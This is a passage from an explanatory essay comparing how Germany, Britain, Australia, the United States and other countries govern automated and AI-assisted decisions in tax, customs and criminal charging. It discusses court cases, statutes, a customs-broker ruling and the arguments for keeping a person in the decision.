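This is an easy way to find the cases that need a person, because the taxpayer often knows what is unusual about the year. It won't help someone who doesn't realise anything is wrong, such as a worker whose employer reported the wrong salary.

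The code also sets rules for the software that decides which returns need checking. The software must send enough randomly chosen returns to officials, and officials must be able to examine any other return they choose. The tax authorities must review the software regularly, but they may keep its details secret if publishing them would help people evade tax. The random checks protect taxpayers and address the selective labels problem.

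### Britain asks whether a person mattered

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

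The ban on automated decisions now covers only those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Other automated decisions are lawful if the organisation tells the person about them and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Similar rules apply to police and prosecutors.

HMRC's Child Benefit checks show how little this test might achieve by itself. The temporary staff's part in stopping payments is hard to call meaningful, because they had not yet looked at the payroll records. But under the new Act, HMRC could lawfully have made the same decision without any staff if it had told claimants about it and offered them a human review. Most of the claimants turned out to be eligible. The rules on human involvement don't set how often decisions must be right, although other parts of data protection law require accurate data.

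### Australia asks whether anyone decided

In Australia, a taxpayer can lose out when no person makes the decision. A tax officer typed figures into a template, and a computer produced a letter telling a man named Pintarich that paying about A$839,000 would clear his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never made up his mind to waive the interest, so the letter wasn't a decision. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that automated systems were making this idea outdated.

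The majority's view is reasonable if the letter is seen as a typing error, but alarming when computers produce most of an agency's letters. People usually challenge an official decision in court by showing that it was unlawful, so they may have nothing to challenge if there was no decision.

Parliament can avoid the problem by statute. Australia's Customs Act lets the head of customs arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats the results as an official's own. Under a provision like this, an importer could challenge a value set by a program in the ordinary way, even if no person had considered it.

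### American rules depend on the agency

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office, which sets extra duties for *high-impact* AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding or significant effect" on people's rights or safety, as FedScoop quotes the definition.

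Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train their operators. They must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a person. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these duties. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies rather than a statute, so a taxpayer probably couldn't sue over a breach.

The term "principal basis" is open to interpretation. The IRS could argue that an audit score isn't the principal basis of a tax bill, since an examiner works out what the person owes, but the score may still be the main reason the person is audited. A customs value that officers had to adopt would fit the definition much better, as would a charge that federal prosecutors copied from software. The memorandum doesn't bind the county and state prosecutors who bring most American criminal cases. Salt Lake County,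 for example, refuses to delegate charging to AI under its own policy.

A requirement for human approval can favour automation, as it does in one US federal tax rule. A supervisor must approve most tax penalties in writing, but Congress exempted penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied this exemption to a penalty that IRS software had proposed with no examiner involved. As a result, nobody has to approve a penalty that software proposes if the taxpayer never replies, even though a second person would have to approve the same penalty if an examiner proposed it.

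Several other countries have general rules that apply to tax decisions. According to Byrnes, Brazilian law gives people the right to have solely automated decisions reviewed and explained, while India relies more on constitutional rights, the taxpayer's chance to respond, and the courts.

### A licence to file

American customs law also reserves some work on the importer's side. Preparing import filings for someone else counts as "customs business", which requires a broker's licence. In January 2026, US Customs and Border Protection ruled on an unlicensed company whose online platform used AI to help importers. Diaz (2026), in *Even AI Needs A License*, describes how the agency treated its four services:

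| Service | Allowed without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Introducing importers to licensed brokers | Yes, if the company stays out of decisions about the filing |
| Extracting data from shipping documents for the filing | No |
| Suggesting tariff codes | Only to six digits |
| Submitting the form that registers a new importer | No |

The six-digit limit matches a division in the tariff code. The first six digits come from the international list, but the United States sets its duty rates at eight digits. A six-digit suggestion identifies the general type of goods, while a longer one can determine how much duty the importer owes. In *CBP clarifies limits for importer services tech platforms*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that a platform that suggested eight or ten digits to customers who use a broker through it would in effect be telling the broker how to prepare the filing.

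Barnes Richardson, another law firm, notes that the agency had never before stated explicitly that submitting the registration form for someone else requires a licence.

Diaz concludes that AI can connect people but can't replace brokers. That goes a little further than the ruling, which limits only unlicensed companies. A licensed broker could presumably use the same software to suggest all ten digits if the broker supervised the work and took responsibility for it. An importer can also file for its own goods without a licence. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a person must choose the code, only that work done for an importer must stay with someone who can lose a licence for getting it wrong.

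### Why keep a decision for a person

Accountability is the most practical reason to reserve a decision for a person. A court can question an official under oath and an agency can discipline one, but neither can do much to hold a model accountable. Byrnes would let AI gather records and draft letters but never issue an assessment, impose a penalty, seize property or refer someone for prosecution. His rule would forbid the automatic assessments that Germany has allowed since 2017.

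However, naming an official does little good unless that official can change the result. A Ghanaian port officer who can't lower a customs value shouldn't be held responsible for an overvaluation. It would be fairer to hold the head of the agency responsible for what the software does, and a statute can do that without requiring anyone to review each case.

People also deserve reasons, which is a much stronger argument against a model like the Pudong charging program than against a computer that applies a tax formula. The computer can show exactly how it applied the formula, whereas an official may make up a respectable reason for a hunch. But a prosecutor has to decide whether a case *should* go to court, and even a complete list of the facts that moved a model's score doesn't settle that.

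The argument from dignity is that being accused or punished is different from receiving a bill. Charging someone means telling them they have done wrong, and many people would feel that only another person is in a position to do that. On this view, a machine shouldn't bring charges even if it made fewer mistakes than prosecutors. Similarly, the AI Act's recital on courts requires final decisions by judges to remain "a human-driven activity".

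This argument about dignity is hard to extend to routine tax. Half of the property owners surveyed in Dakar preferred a formula to an official's judgement for their region. Few people feel insulted when a computer adds up their wages, and a taxpayer may find it more degrading to plead with an official who dislikes them. In criminal cases, someone who waits a year in jail for an overworked prosecutor to read their file might also not feel that the delay respects their dignity.

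### Why let a machine decide

Human decisions take time. South Africa issued 5.8 million automatic assessments in 2025. If an official had spent ten minutes on each, the work would have taken:

5.8 million × 10 minutes ÷ 60 = about 967,000 hours

That is a year's work for more than 480 people, mostly spent confirming results that nobody disputed, while taxpayers waited for their refunds.

People are also inconsistent. American prosecutors, for example, disagreed widely about the knife case. Supervisors and written guidelines would reduce these differences, as supporters of reserving decisions for a person can point out, but many offices have had decades to introduce them and have not done so.

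Another problem with a sign-off rule is that an agency can comply by paying reviewers to sign files they have no time to read. The process then looks lawful and costs the agency little. Courts can refuse to treat this as meaningful involvement, but only if somebody sues and finds out how long the review took.

Most of these laws compromise by giving people a right to a human on request, which avoids much of this waste but leaves mistakes uncorrected when people don't ask. Suppose a computer issues 100,000 assessments and 5% are wrong. If a fifth of the 5,000 people affected ask for a review, and the reviewers correct every mistake they see, 4,000 people are still left with a wrong assessment. Those who don't ask may be the people least able to read an official letter, and the agency may take their silence as a sign that its software works well.

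Germany's random checks are a partial remedy. If officials checked 500 of these assessments at random, they would expect to find about 25 errors, enough to show that thousands of people were paying the wrong amount without complaining. The agency could then look for the cause and correct the other assessments affected, which an individual right to human review does not require it to do.
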